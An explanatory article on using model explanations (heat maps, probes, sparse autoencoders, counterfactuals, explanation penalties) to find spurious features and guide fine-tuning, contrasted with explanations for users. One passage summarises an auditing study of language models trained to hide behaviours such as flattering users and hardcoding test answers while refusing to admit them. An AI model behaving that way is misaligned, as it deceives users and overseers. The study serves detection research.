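# Using model explanations to guide fine-tuning, and how explanations for debugging differ from explanations for users

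## What a model explanation is and who asks for one

A model explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. It may identify the parts of the input that mattered, the concepts the model represented internally, the training examples that shaped its behaviour, or the changes to the input that would have altered the result. Developers use explanations to find faults in a model and then retrain it. People affected by a model's output, such as loan applicants and patients, also ask for explanations, but usually to answer quite different questions.

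*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a trained image-recognition network that a hospital is about to use to detect knee arthritis in radiographs. Nobody has told her that the network relies on a hospital tag in the image instead of the joint. Real networks can have this kind of fault. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) found that their own hip-fracture network drew mainly on traces of patient characteristics and hospital procedure, including which scanner took the picture. When they balanced these factors across the test cases, the network did no better than chance.

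The engineer wants to know whether the network uses anything besides the joint and, if so, how to stop it. The doctor must decide how much weight to give one prediction about one patient. Badgeley and colleagues point out that a doctor who combines the prediction with the patient's age and history may count the same information twice, because the network may already have extracted it from the image. The patient wants to know why she has this diagnosis, whether it could be wrong and what she can do about it. A picture of her radiograph with the tag highlighted would settle the engineer's question. The patient might learn from it that something had gone wrong, if someone interpreted it for her, but not whether she has arthritis.

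### How a model comes to rely on the wrong thing

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to bring its outputs closer to the correct labels on a set of examples. The developer usually looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where h(xᵢ) is the model's output on example i, yᵢ is the correct label and the loss ℓ measures how far the output is from the label. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, often on a smaller or different data set or with a different loss.

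That formula does not distinguish a right answer based on the cartilage from one based on the tag. If anything, a network is more likely to use the tag, because networks tend to settle on whichever predictive cue is easiest to fit, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The tag is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists others from medical imaging, including the make of an MRI scanner, left–right markers on X-rays and a surgeon's ink on the skin. Identifying a feature as spurious requires knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that hip fractures really are associated with old age but are not caused by the scanner model. Reliance on spurious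 features is also called "shortcut learning" or the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals.

Ordinary testing misses the problem because the data held back for testing usually come from the same source and carry the same tags. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 knee radiographs, half of them arthritic, and the tag appears on 475 of the arthritic ones and 25 of the healthy ones. A network that reads only the tag would classify 950 correctly, or 95%. It would also score about 95% on the test data, so developers would see no sign of a problem.

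Two other measures do detect it. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data that differ systematically from the training data. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), for instance, targets test data in which the link between spurious feature and label is weaker or reversed. At a second hospital that tags half of all its radiographs regardless of disease, the tag-reading network would score 50%. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) forms the groups by crossing the label with the spurious feature, which here gives four: arthritic with tag, arthritic without, healthy with, and healthy without. The network gets every arthritic knee without a tag wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero even at the first hospital. But somebody must already suspect the tag to build either test. Explanations are attractive to developers partly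 because they might reveal such a feature before anyone suspects it.

### Four kinds of explanation

For each kind of explanation, the table lists the input, the output, and what the engineer might see if the explanation worked well on the knee network.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | On the knee network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | One input and the model's prediction for it | A score for each part of the input | A heat map with the tag lit up |
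| Internal features | The network's activations, meaning the numbers its units produce as it processes an input | Readings of recognisable concepts | A feature that is active whenever the tag is present |
| Training-data attribution | One prediction and the training set | A score for each training example | A ranking with tagged radiographs at the top |
| Counterfactual explanation | One input and a different decision | A slightly altered input that would get that decision | The same image without the tag, now classed as healthy |

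The simplest attributions are input gradients. They measure how much the score for "arthritis" would change if each pixel changed very slightly on its own. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) turned these values into saliency maps, pictures that highlight the areas that matter for a class. Gradients take little computation, but they describe only the effect of tiny changes. When a score has levelled off near its maximum, the gradient can be close to zero even for a pixel that helped raise it.

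*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes larger changes to the input. It divides an image into patches, greys out random selections of them and records the model's prediction for each altered version. It then fits a simple linear model to these results, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original, and the linear model's weight on each patch becomes that patch's attribution. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f in the neighbourhood πₓ of the input x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For a text or a patient record, words or symptoms take the place of patches. In one illustration, the model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The choice of parts limits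 what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no set of patches can explain because no particular patch is responsible for the label.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who cooperated to earn it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses them as the basis for SHAP, a widely used attribution method. For example, an invented credit model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10%. For one applicant, it predicts 16% from her income alone, 20% from her missed payments alone and 34% from both. If income comes first, it adds 6 points and the missed payments add 18. In the other order, the missed payments add 10 points and income adds 14. Averaging over the two orders gives income 10 points and missed payments 14, which together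 account exactly for the rise from 10% to 34%. M features have 2ᴹ possible combinations, so practical versions approximate the values.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that split a prediction into a sum of contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Calculating Shapley values requires predictions from only some of the features, such as income alone, but the model needs a full application form. The developer can fill in the missing entries from applicants at random, or from applicants with a similar income. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that the two choices give the same scores only when the features are statistically independent,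 which income and missed payments are unlikely to be. They trace many disagreements between attribution methods to such choices, and argue that any published heat map should state them. They also warn against treating an attribution as a causal effect, since a large score for income does not by itself show what a pay rise would do for the applicant.

Attributions concern the input. To look inside the network, a developer can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's activations whether some concept is present. Probes can also track how a prediction develops through the network. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 probes at successive depths of a chest X-ray network, trained each to predict the disease, and compared their confidence on patients with and without a chest drain. Training a probe requires labelled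 examples, so someone has to think of the concept first.

A sparse autoencoder works without that. It is a small network that turns each set of activations h into a list z whose entries are mostly zero, then approximately rebuilds h as b + Dz. Each column of D is a direction in the activations and a candidate internal feature. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number or size of the nonzero entries in z. A person or another model must then work out what each feature stands for from the inputs that activate it. Neither technique shows that the model being explained uses what the technique finds. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature linked to sentiment. The feature may predict a text's sentiment, let a developer steer the model's output towards a sentiment, or play a part in the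 model's own judgement of sentiment, and each of these claims needs its own test.

Training-data attribution traces a model's prediction to the training examples that influenced it. The direct approach is to remove one example, retrain the model, see how the prediction changes, and repeat for every other example, which takes too much computation for a large model. Influence functions estimate the same change without retraining, using the gradient of the loss and its curvature around the trained parameters, as Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. A developer might use the scores to find mislabelled examples, but the scores do not show why an example mattered. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a training example may score highly because it shares some feature with the case at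 hand other than the one the developer has in mind. For example, a tagged radiograph of an arthritic knee could score highest because of either the tag or the knee.

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input that would flip the decision, such as "had your income been £3,000 higher, you would have got the loan". It needs no scores. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people affected by a decision understand it, contest it or get a different one in future. An explanation offers recourse only if the person can make the change, so "had you been ten years younger" offers none. Developers also use counterfactuals, since a diagnosis that flips when someone erases a tag is a clear sign of a fault.

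### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes and plausible if it matches what people expect. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for separating the two because researchers often conflated them. In the knee case, a heat map centred on the joint would look right to any radiologist but be unfaithful. The engineer needs the heat map centred on the tag, which is faithful even though it looks absurd.

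An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. Asking people whether an explanation seems faithful is not a good test either, because if they knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation.

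Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself. A common test deletes the parts of the input with the highest scores and checks whether the prediction changes. But He, Chen and colleagues (2023) warn in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* that deleting random parts can change the prediction just as much, though no one would accept a random selection as an explanation. All such tests are indirect. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rest on different assumptions and can give different results depending on the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be perfectly faithful and suggested asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and inputs.

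Large language models make this problem worse because they can explain themselves in fluent prose. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that these self-explanations are often highly plausible but that their faithfulness is doubtful, because the model generates them by the same process as its answers and has no separate access to how it reached those answers. They add that plausibility depends on the reader, since technical vocabulary may convince a patient of faulty reasoning that a doctor would spot.

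### Developers, operators and decision recipients

In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argued that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying for whom. They distinguished six roles, including auditors and the people whose data went into training. The three that matter most for using explanations during and after fine-tuning are the developer, who builds the model; the operator, the professional who acts on its output; and the decision recipient, the person the decision is about. These roles can overlap, as when someone who follows a route-planning app is both operator and recipient. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves over whether the doctor or the patient makes the final treatment decision.

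According to *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025), developers typically know a lot about models and less about fields such as medicine or lending, operators know a lot about their field and less about models, and recipients often know little about either. The paper therefore assigns gradient attributions and sparse autoencoders to developers, and counterfactual explanations to operators and recipients. This is a sensible starting point for design, but it relies on generalizations that don't fit everyone in a group, such as a patient who is also a radiologist.

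The people involved differ in their interests as well as their knowledge. A loan applicant may want to learn how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may worry that an applicant who understands the model too well will game it. A debugging explanation, which is meant to help a developer find or fix a fault, involves no such conflict because the developer wants to see everything and is allowed to.

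Do models become more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data and on the group they get wrong most often, when developers act on explanations? And do the same explanations help the people the models make decisions about? The answers could easily differ. A crude heat map might help the engineer find the tag and improve the network, but mean nothing to a patient. The applicant who learns that another £3,000 of income would have got her the loan can act on that, even if it doesn't help the lender's developers improve their model.

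## Finding a model's faults with explanations

A developer who uses explanations to find a model's faults usually works in four steps. She computes explanations for many cases, groups similar explanations, and guesses from the groups which spurious feature the model might be using. She then tests this guess by adding or removing the feature and checking whether the prediction changes.

### From heat maps to a confirmed fault

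Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two image classifiers, a deep network and an older type of model, trained on the same 20 classes of object. Both recognised horses well. To see how, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the model's output score backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each unit divides its share R among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. The pixel scores add up to the original output.

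The deep network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. To confirm the fault, the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the older model's "horse" score and left the deep network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer switched from car to horse.

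Inspecting heat maps one by one takes a long time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, a method that groups them automatically. It shrinks all the heat maps for a class to a common size, clusters them and shows a person the few clusters that are clearly separate. In the older model's heat maps for horses, it found four clusters: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. The tag probably formed two clusters because SpRAy compares heat maps position by position, which suggests that it would work poorly for a spurious feature whose position varies from image to image.

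SpRAy also found a fault in how the deep network classified aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they looked through its heat maps for all 20 classes. Clustering separated out a group of aeroplane pictures in which the network relied on the borders. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed sharply. A person still had to look at the cluster and recognise that borders have nothing to do with aeroplanes.

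### The asthma example

A model can also go wrong by learning a true pattern in its data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A hospital that followed the model might have sent home the patients who most needed that care.

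Caruana and colleagues returned to the data, which covered 14,199 patients, with a model that people can read in full. It has the form g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ). Each feature has its own curve, as do a few pairs of features, and the prediction depends on the sum of the curves. Because the curves are the model itself, they represent it exactly. The asthma curve showed the same pattern as the old rule, as did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. An odd curve for heart rate led them to discover that staff had apparently entered every rate between 40 and 120 as zero, meaning normal.

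If deleting asthma from a patient's record raised the predicted risk, that would show that the model uses asthma, but not whether it should. Accuracy on held-out patients would not show this either, because those patients received the same special care. Whether the model should use asthma depends on what the model is for. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes such a model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care, whereas a doctor needs to know what would happen without that care.

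### Which faults attributions reveal

The tag, the padding and the asthma pattern are all successes, which researchers are more likely to publish than failures. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran a fairer test by planting faults in image classifiers and checking which ones attributions revealed. They sorted faults into three classes. Data contamination is a defect in the training inputs or labels. Model contamination is a defect in the parameters, for example when a bug resets some of them. Test-time contamination is a mismatch between the training data and the inputs the model later receives.

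| Class of fault | What the researchers did | What the attributions showed |
|---|---|---|
| Data contamination (spurious feature) | Put every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Caught: the heat maps highlighted the background |
| Data contamination (wrong labels) | Flipped the labels of 10% of the training images | Missed: an image's heat map looked similar whether its label was right or wrong |
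| Model contamination | Reset the network's layers to random values, starting from the top | Missed by guided backpropagation and related methods, whose heat maps hardly changed |
| Test-time contamination | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on digits, animals or everyday objects | Often missed by eye: the heat maps could look normal, although the ranking of the pixels had usually changed completely |

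The attribution methods did well in the test with spurious backgrounds. The classifier got 97% of pictures right when they contained only sky or bamboo and no animal, so it had learned the spurious feature. The researchers compared heat maps using structural similarity, a measure that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against a realistic version of the heat map they should have produced, but two scored below 0.1 against a stricter version that spread all the weight over the background.

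In another study, He and colleagues found larger differences between methods. They trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes above coasts and cats in bedrooms. It got 97% of such pictures right, but only 65% once they swapped the backgrounds. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, produced heat maps with a similarity of only 0.25 to the correct answer. A smoothed and squared version of the same method scored 0.81. A developer who used the plain version would have seen the aeroplane highlighted along with the sky, and might have concluded that the classifier was fine.

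In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. They firmly rejected the models with wrong labels or reset layers, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. They had more trouble judging the model that relied on backgrounds. Most said its heat maps did not highlight what they expected, yet the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, and some still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about. But those people would also find it harder to say which parts of the image should matter.

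### Known and unknown faults

The experimenters in these tests knew what they had planted, but the engineer with the knee network does not have that advantage. Adebayo and colleagues studied her situation in a 2022 paper. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand radiographs, grade arthritis from knee radiographs and identify dog breeds. In the training images of a single class, they planted one of three signals: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background.

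They first had to establish which networks relied on a signal, so they defined a spurious score. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the signal's class, added the signal, and measured what share the network now assigned to that class. The score is P[f(x with signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j], where j is the signal's class. They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for at least one signal, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. They left out networks in between, which rely on a signal some of the time.

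Three measures then compared the heat maps:

- The known-signal measure takes a spurious network and a tagged image, and asks how closely the heat map matches an ideal one that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes images without the tag and asks how similar the spurious network's heat maps are to the normal network's. A high score is bad, because somebody looking at ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
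- The false-alarm measure takes tagged images and compares the two networks again. A high score is bad here too, because the heat maps would give a sound network the same appearance as a faulty one.

On the bone-age networks with the tag, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the known-signal measure, so they highlighted the tag. But they also scored between 0.51 and 0.68 on the false-alarm measure. Even for the normal network, which ignored the tag, the heat maps had similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61 when compared with the ideal heat map for a network that used only the tag. Results for the stripes were similar. Every method failed on the blur, with known-signal scores between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks, even though the experimenters knew exactly where it was.

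Three of the four methods had cause-for-concern scores between 0.35 and 0.39 on the bone-age task. The study's scale counts this as weak similarity, so the two networks' heat maps did differ on untagged images. That difference would rarely help in practice, because the engineer has no fault-free copy of her network to compare with, and a heat map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag that isn't there.

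Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation and training-data attribution. Concept activation trains a probe for a concept the user names, then measures how strongly the score for a class responds to that concept. It detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the experimenters tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. But when they tested only for the bones a radiologist would examine, the spurious and normal networks looked alike. Training-data attribution put more tagged images at the top of its rankings for a spurious network than for a normal one, as long as the experimenters started from a tagged image.

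Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend dog-breed models for deployment. The researchers told only one group about possible spurious signals. In the uninformed group, the median rating for a spurious model was 4 out of 5 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. Explanations therefore made people doubt the model more but not reject it. Some of that doubt was unrelated to the fault, since people who saw influential training examples also gave the normal model a 3. In the informed group, only people using concept activation rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2. Those who saw heat maps still gave it a 3.

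It matters a great deal whether the developer already suspects the fault, because each method requires a choice that she has no good way to make without a suspicion. For a heat map, she must choose an image that contains the tag and ask about the class that the tag goes with. For concept activation, she must collect examples of tags, and for training-data attribution she must start from a tagged case. If 1% of radiographs carry a tag and she inspects 50 heat maps at random, the chance that she sees even one tagged image is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If she does see one, she must still recognise the highlighted tag as a sign of a fault rather than a false alarm.

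This also explains why Lapuschkin and colleagues could find the padding fault without suspecting it. Their clustering covered every image, including all those with padding, and the fault was visible and always in the same place. Clustering would be much less likely to expose a blur. Adebayo and colleagues tried another automatic method, which cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag as a segment in only 25% of the images they tested, and failed on the stripes and the blur.

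### Automated searches in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to identify suspect cues automatically. *SpurLens* (2025) does this for models that take both images and text. It uses an object detector to find which pictures contain each of a list of possible cues, then measures how much better the model recognises the target object when a cue is present. The cue with the largest gap is the main suspect. But pictures with and without a cue may differ in other ways, so the gap is a correlation and the model's reliance on the cue still needs confirming. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches a vision network for internal features that the network relies on to recognise a class but that seldom accompany the class in unbiased data. It found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier work had reported.

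In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), a language-model agent investigates a vision model and revises its conclusions over several rounds. On 130 vision models built with 18 types of planted fault, it consistently did better than versions that did not reflect on their findings. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses counterfactual explanations and feedback from a "teacher", and works without anyone naming the spurious feature in advance. The teacher still needs knowledge of the subject, but responding to what the search has found is easier than guessing the fault from nothing.

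*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents the most complete of these procedures for text and applies it to classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as small programs that return true or false, for example by checking whether the second sentence contains "never". The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. A language model then rewrites sentences to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and a different model checks the result. Finally, the system measures how far the classifier's probability falls for the label that the pattern predicts. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

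The system selected ten patterns from the training data, and the rewriting test confirmed that BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of them. RoBERTa, a later related model trained on the same sentence pairs, relied on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, was very strongly associated with contradiction (an odds ratio of 10), but neither model relied on it. A developer who had looked only at the data would have wrongly concluded that both did. When Ravuru and Srivastava tried the system on film reviews, it found many words that predicted the label but could not confirm reliance on any of them. They had expected this, because words like "wonderful" are part of what makes a review positive.

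The system also searched data on which chatbot answers people prefer, but without the rewriting test. The search never proposes spurious features that depend on topic or style, because they are hard to write as simple true-or-false programs. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which features these models exploit. That makes the results easy to check, but it means the main test was whether the system could rediscover known faults.

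Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closer to the engineer's problem in *AuditBench*, which used large language models. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and not to admit to it. An agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. One of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58% when it had the best tool. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue, and did not look inside the model.

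Tools that looked inside the model helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with stronger training against confession they lowered it by about four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall but helped in some cases. For one model biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, though two of the tools that only prompted the model reached 15. In another case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. The sparse autoencoder showed active features for competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. Adebayo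 and colleagues had found much the same with people using heat maps.

Unknown faults are therefore easier to find than they were in 2022, at least when they leave a trace that a program or a language model can describe in words. The improvement comes more from wider searches of data and behaviour than from better attributions. Its size is hard to measure because researchers can only score these methods against faults that they planted or already knew about. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise on their own. But their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and they expect more capable agents to make better use of the same tools.

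### What a suspicious explanation justifies

Suppose the engineer sees the hospital tag highlighted in a heat map. She should not retrain the network yet, because heat maps also highlighted the tag in networks that did not use it. But she has good reason to test whether her network uses it, for example by pasting the tag onto 200 untagged radiographs that the network classifies as healthy. If the network then classifies 180 of them as arthritic, the spurious score is 0.9, above the threshold that Adebayo and colleagues used.

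She also needs a control because, as He and colleagues warned, even random edits can change a prediction. In their example, a network that looks for security flaws was 100% confident that some code was vulnerable. Deleting the 20% of words that an attribution method ranked highest cut its confidence to 28%, but deleting 20% at random cut it to 12%. So the engineer should also paste a blank rectangle of the same size in the same place. If that changes only 5 of the 200 answers, the tag itself is almost certainly responsible.

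This would show that the tag can change the diagnosis, but the network might still use the joint when there is no tag. To find out, she can erase the tag from arthritic knees and count how many the network still gets right. It is harder to remove a single feature from text. Ravuru and Srivastava often had to remove several patterns from a sentence at once, so they treat the change in prediction as an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. The experiment also cannot show whether the model should use the feature. The answer is obvious for a hospital tag, but answering the question for asthma took someone who knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients.

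If none of the explanations looks suspicious, a developer can conclude very little. The pneumonia researchers were in this position with their neural networks, which on one data set were much better than logistic regression at picking out the patients who would die. The researchers assumed the networks had learned that asthma was protective, and they knew ways to correct this, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they could not read the networks, so they could not tell what else was wrong. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive care, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because, although it had learned the same pattern about asthma, they could see the weight responsible and change it.

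## Adding explanations to the training objective

The pneumonia researchers could repair their logistic regression by changing one weight, but the engineer's knee network has no single weight for the hospital tag. After confirming that the network uses the tag, she has to change its behaviour through further training. One approach is to mark the tag as irrelevant in some training images and add an explanation penalty to the loss. This term grows when the model's attributions fall on parts marked irrelevant, so training favours parameters that predict the labels without those parts.

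### The explanation penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the penalty that most later work builds on or competes with. They start from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For each training example n and each part j of the input, such as a pixel or a column in a patient record, an annotator sets Aₙⱼ to 1 if the part is irrelevant to the label and to 0 otherwise. If a part really is irrelevant, changing it slightly should leave the prediction alone, so the input gradient there should be close to zero. Squaring the gradient at every marked part and adding up the results gives the penalty, and the full loss is:

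L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. The last term is weight decay, a standard addition that keeps the parameters θ small. Unannotated examples add nothing to the middle term, so a developer doesn't have to annotate all the data.

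The loss could instead have rewarded large gradients on the relevant parts, such as the knee joint. Ross and colleagues decided against this because a confident model should often have small gradients even on relevant parts. The gradient on the tag should be zero, but nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on the joint should be.

Suppose a logistic model with two classes gives arthritis the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the tag is an input with weight w. The gradient of log p with respect to the tag is (1 − p)w, and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −pw. Their sum is (1 − 2p)w, which the penalty squares and multiplies by λ. With p = 0.9 and w = 2, the sum is −1.6 and its square is 2.56. If training cuts w to 0.5 while p stays at 0.9, the square falls to 0.16.

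A probability of 0.9 requires z to be about 2.2. If the tag's input is 1 when it is present, the tag originally contributed 2 of this and the rest of the image contributed 0.2. After the change, the tag contributes 0.5, so the rest of the image must contribute 1.7 for p to stay at 0.9. The penalty cannot create evidence in the joint, so if the joint did not predict arthritis, the model would become less accurate.

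At p = 0.5 the penalty is zero, whatever the weight, because the gradients for the two classes cancel. This happens even though the tag can most easily sway an undecided model. The probability changes with the tag at a rate of p(1 − p)w, which for w = 2 is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and only 0.18 at p = 0.9. In a logistic model the zero penalty does little harm, because the same weight applies to every image and the penalty on confident cases will reduce it. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, so borderline cases may get less correction. Ross and colleagues also tried using only the log probability of the predicted class, which would give a penalty of 0.04 in the example with p = 0.9, and found that the sum over classes gave slightly more stable results.

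Choosing λ is awkward because developers normally try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data. If the held-out radiographs carry the same tags, this favours a network that uses them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about the same size. In their tests, a tenfold error in λ made little difference, but a far larger λ reduced the model to random guessing.

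### Decoy MNIST

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digits. Each image has a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network trained without the penalty reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares.

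The researchers found the same pattern in tabular data. They attached measurements of iris flowers to tumour records, so that both predicted the label. Test accuracy was 92% with the flower columns and 81% when they removed those columns from the test data. After training with a penalty on the flower columns, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

These repairs required someone to know which parts of the input were irrelevant. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called "find-another-explanation" for cases where nobody does. A developer trains one network normally and notes which parts of each input have the largest gradients. She marks those parts as irrelevant and trains a second network, which has to find another way to predict the labels. She then adds the parts with the largest gradients in the second network to the list and trains a third, repeating the process until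 accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert picks the network that relies on sensible evidence.

On Decoy MNIST, the second network recovered the baseline accuracy even though no one had marked the squares. By the last round, some networks had started using the squares again. The method therefore produces candidate networks, and the expert still has to recognise the right one. In the knee example, she could compare a network that uses the tag with one that doesn't.

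### What else a penalty can constrain

A gradient penalty works on Decoy MNIST partly because the square never overlaps the digit. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) tried a harder case in which each digit had its own colour during training and the colours were inverted in the test. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so there is no irrelevant region to mark. Ordinary training and the gradient penalty both gave 0.2% accuracy on the test images, worse than the 10% expected from guessing.

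Rieger and colleagues used contextual decomposition, an attribution method that follows a chosen group of inputs forward through the network. It splits the network's score into β, the group's contribution, and γ, everything else. The penalty is the distance between β and a target that the developer chooses, usually zero. Because the method can score groups, the researchers could penalise the contributions of individual pixels, which carry only colour, without penalising combinations of pixels, which carry shape. Accuracy rose to 31%, well above the alternatives but far below what the same kind of network achieves on normal digits, so most of the reliance on colour probably remained.

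The researchers also tested their penalty on a real fault in a public collection of skin photographs, where about half of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the skin and none of the cancers do. They located the patches with a program that looked for areas unlike typical Caucasian skin, a rule that would need changing for patients with darker skin. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that are correct. On test images without patches, the score was 0.56 after ordinary training and 0.61 with their penalty. Leaving the patched photographs out of the training data gave 0.59. The gradient penalty lowered the score to 0.46, although memory limits forced the researchers to train that version in smaller batches and try fewer settings.

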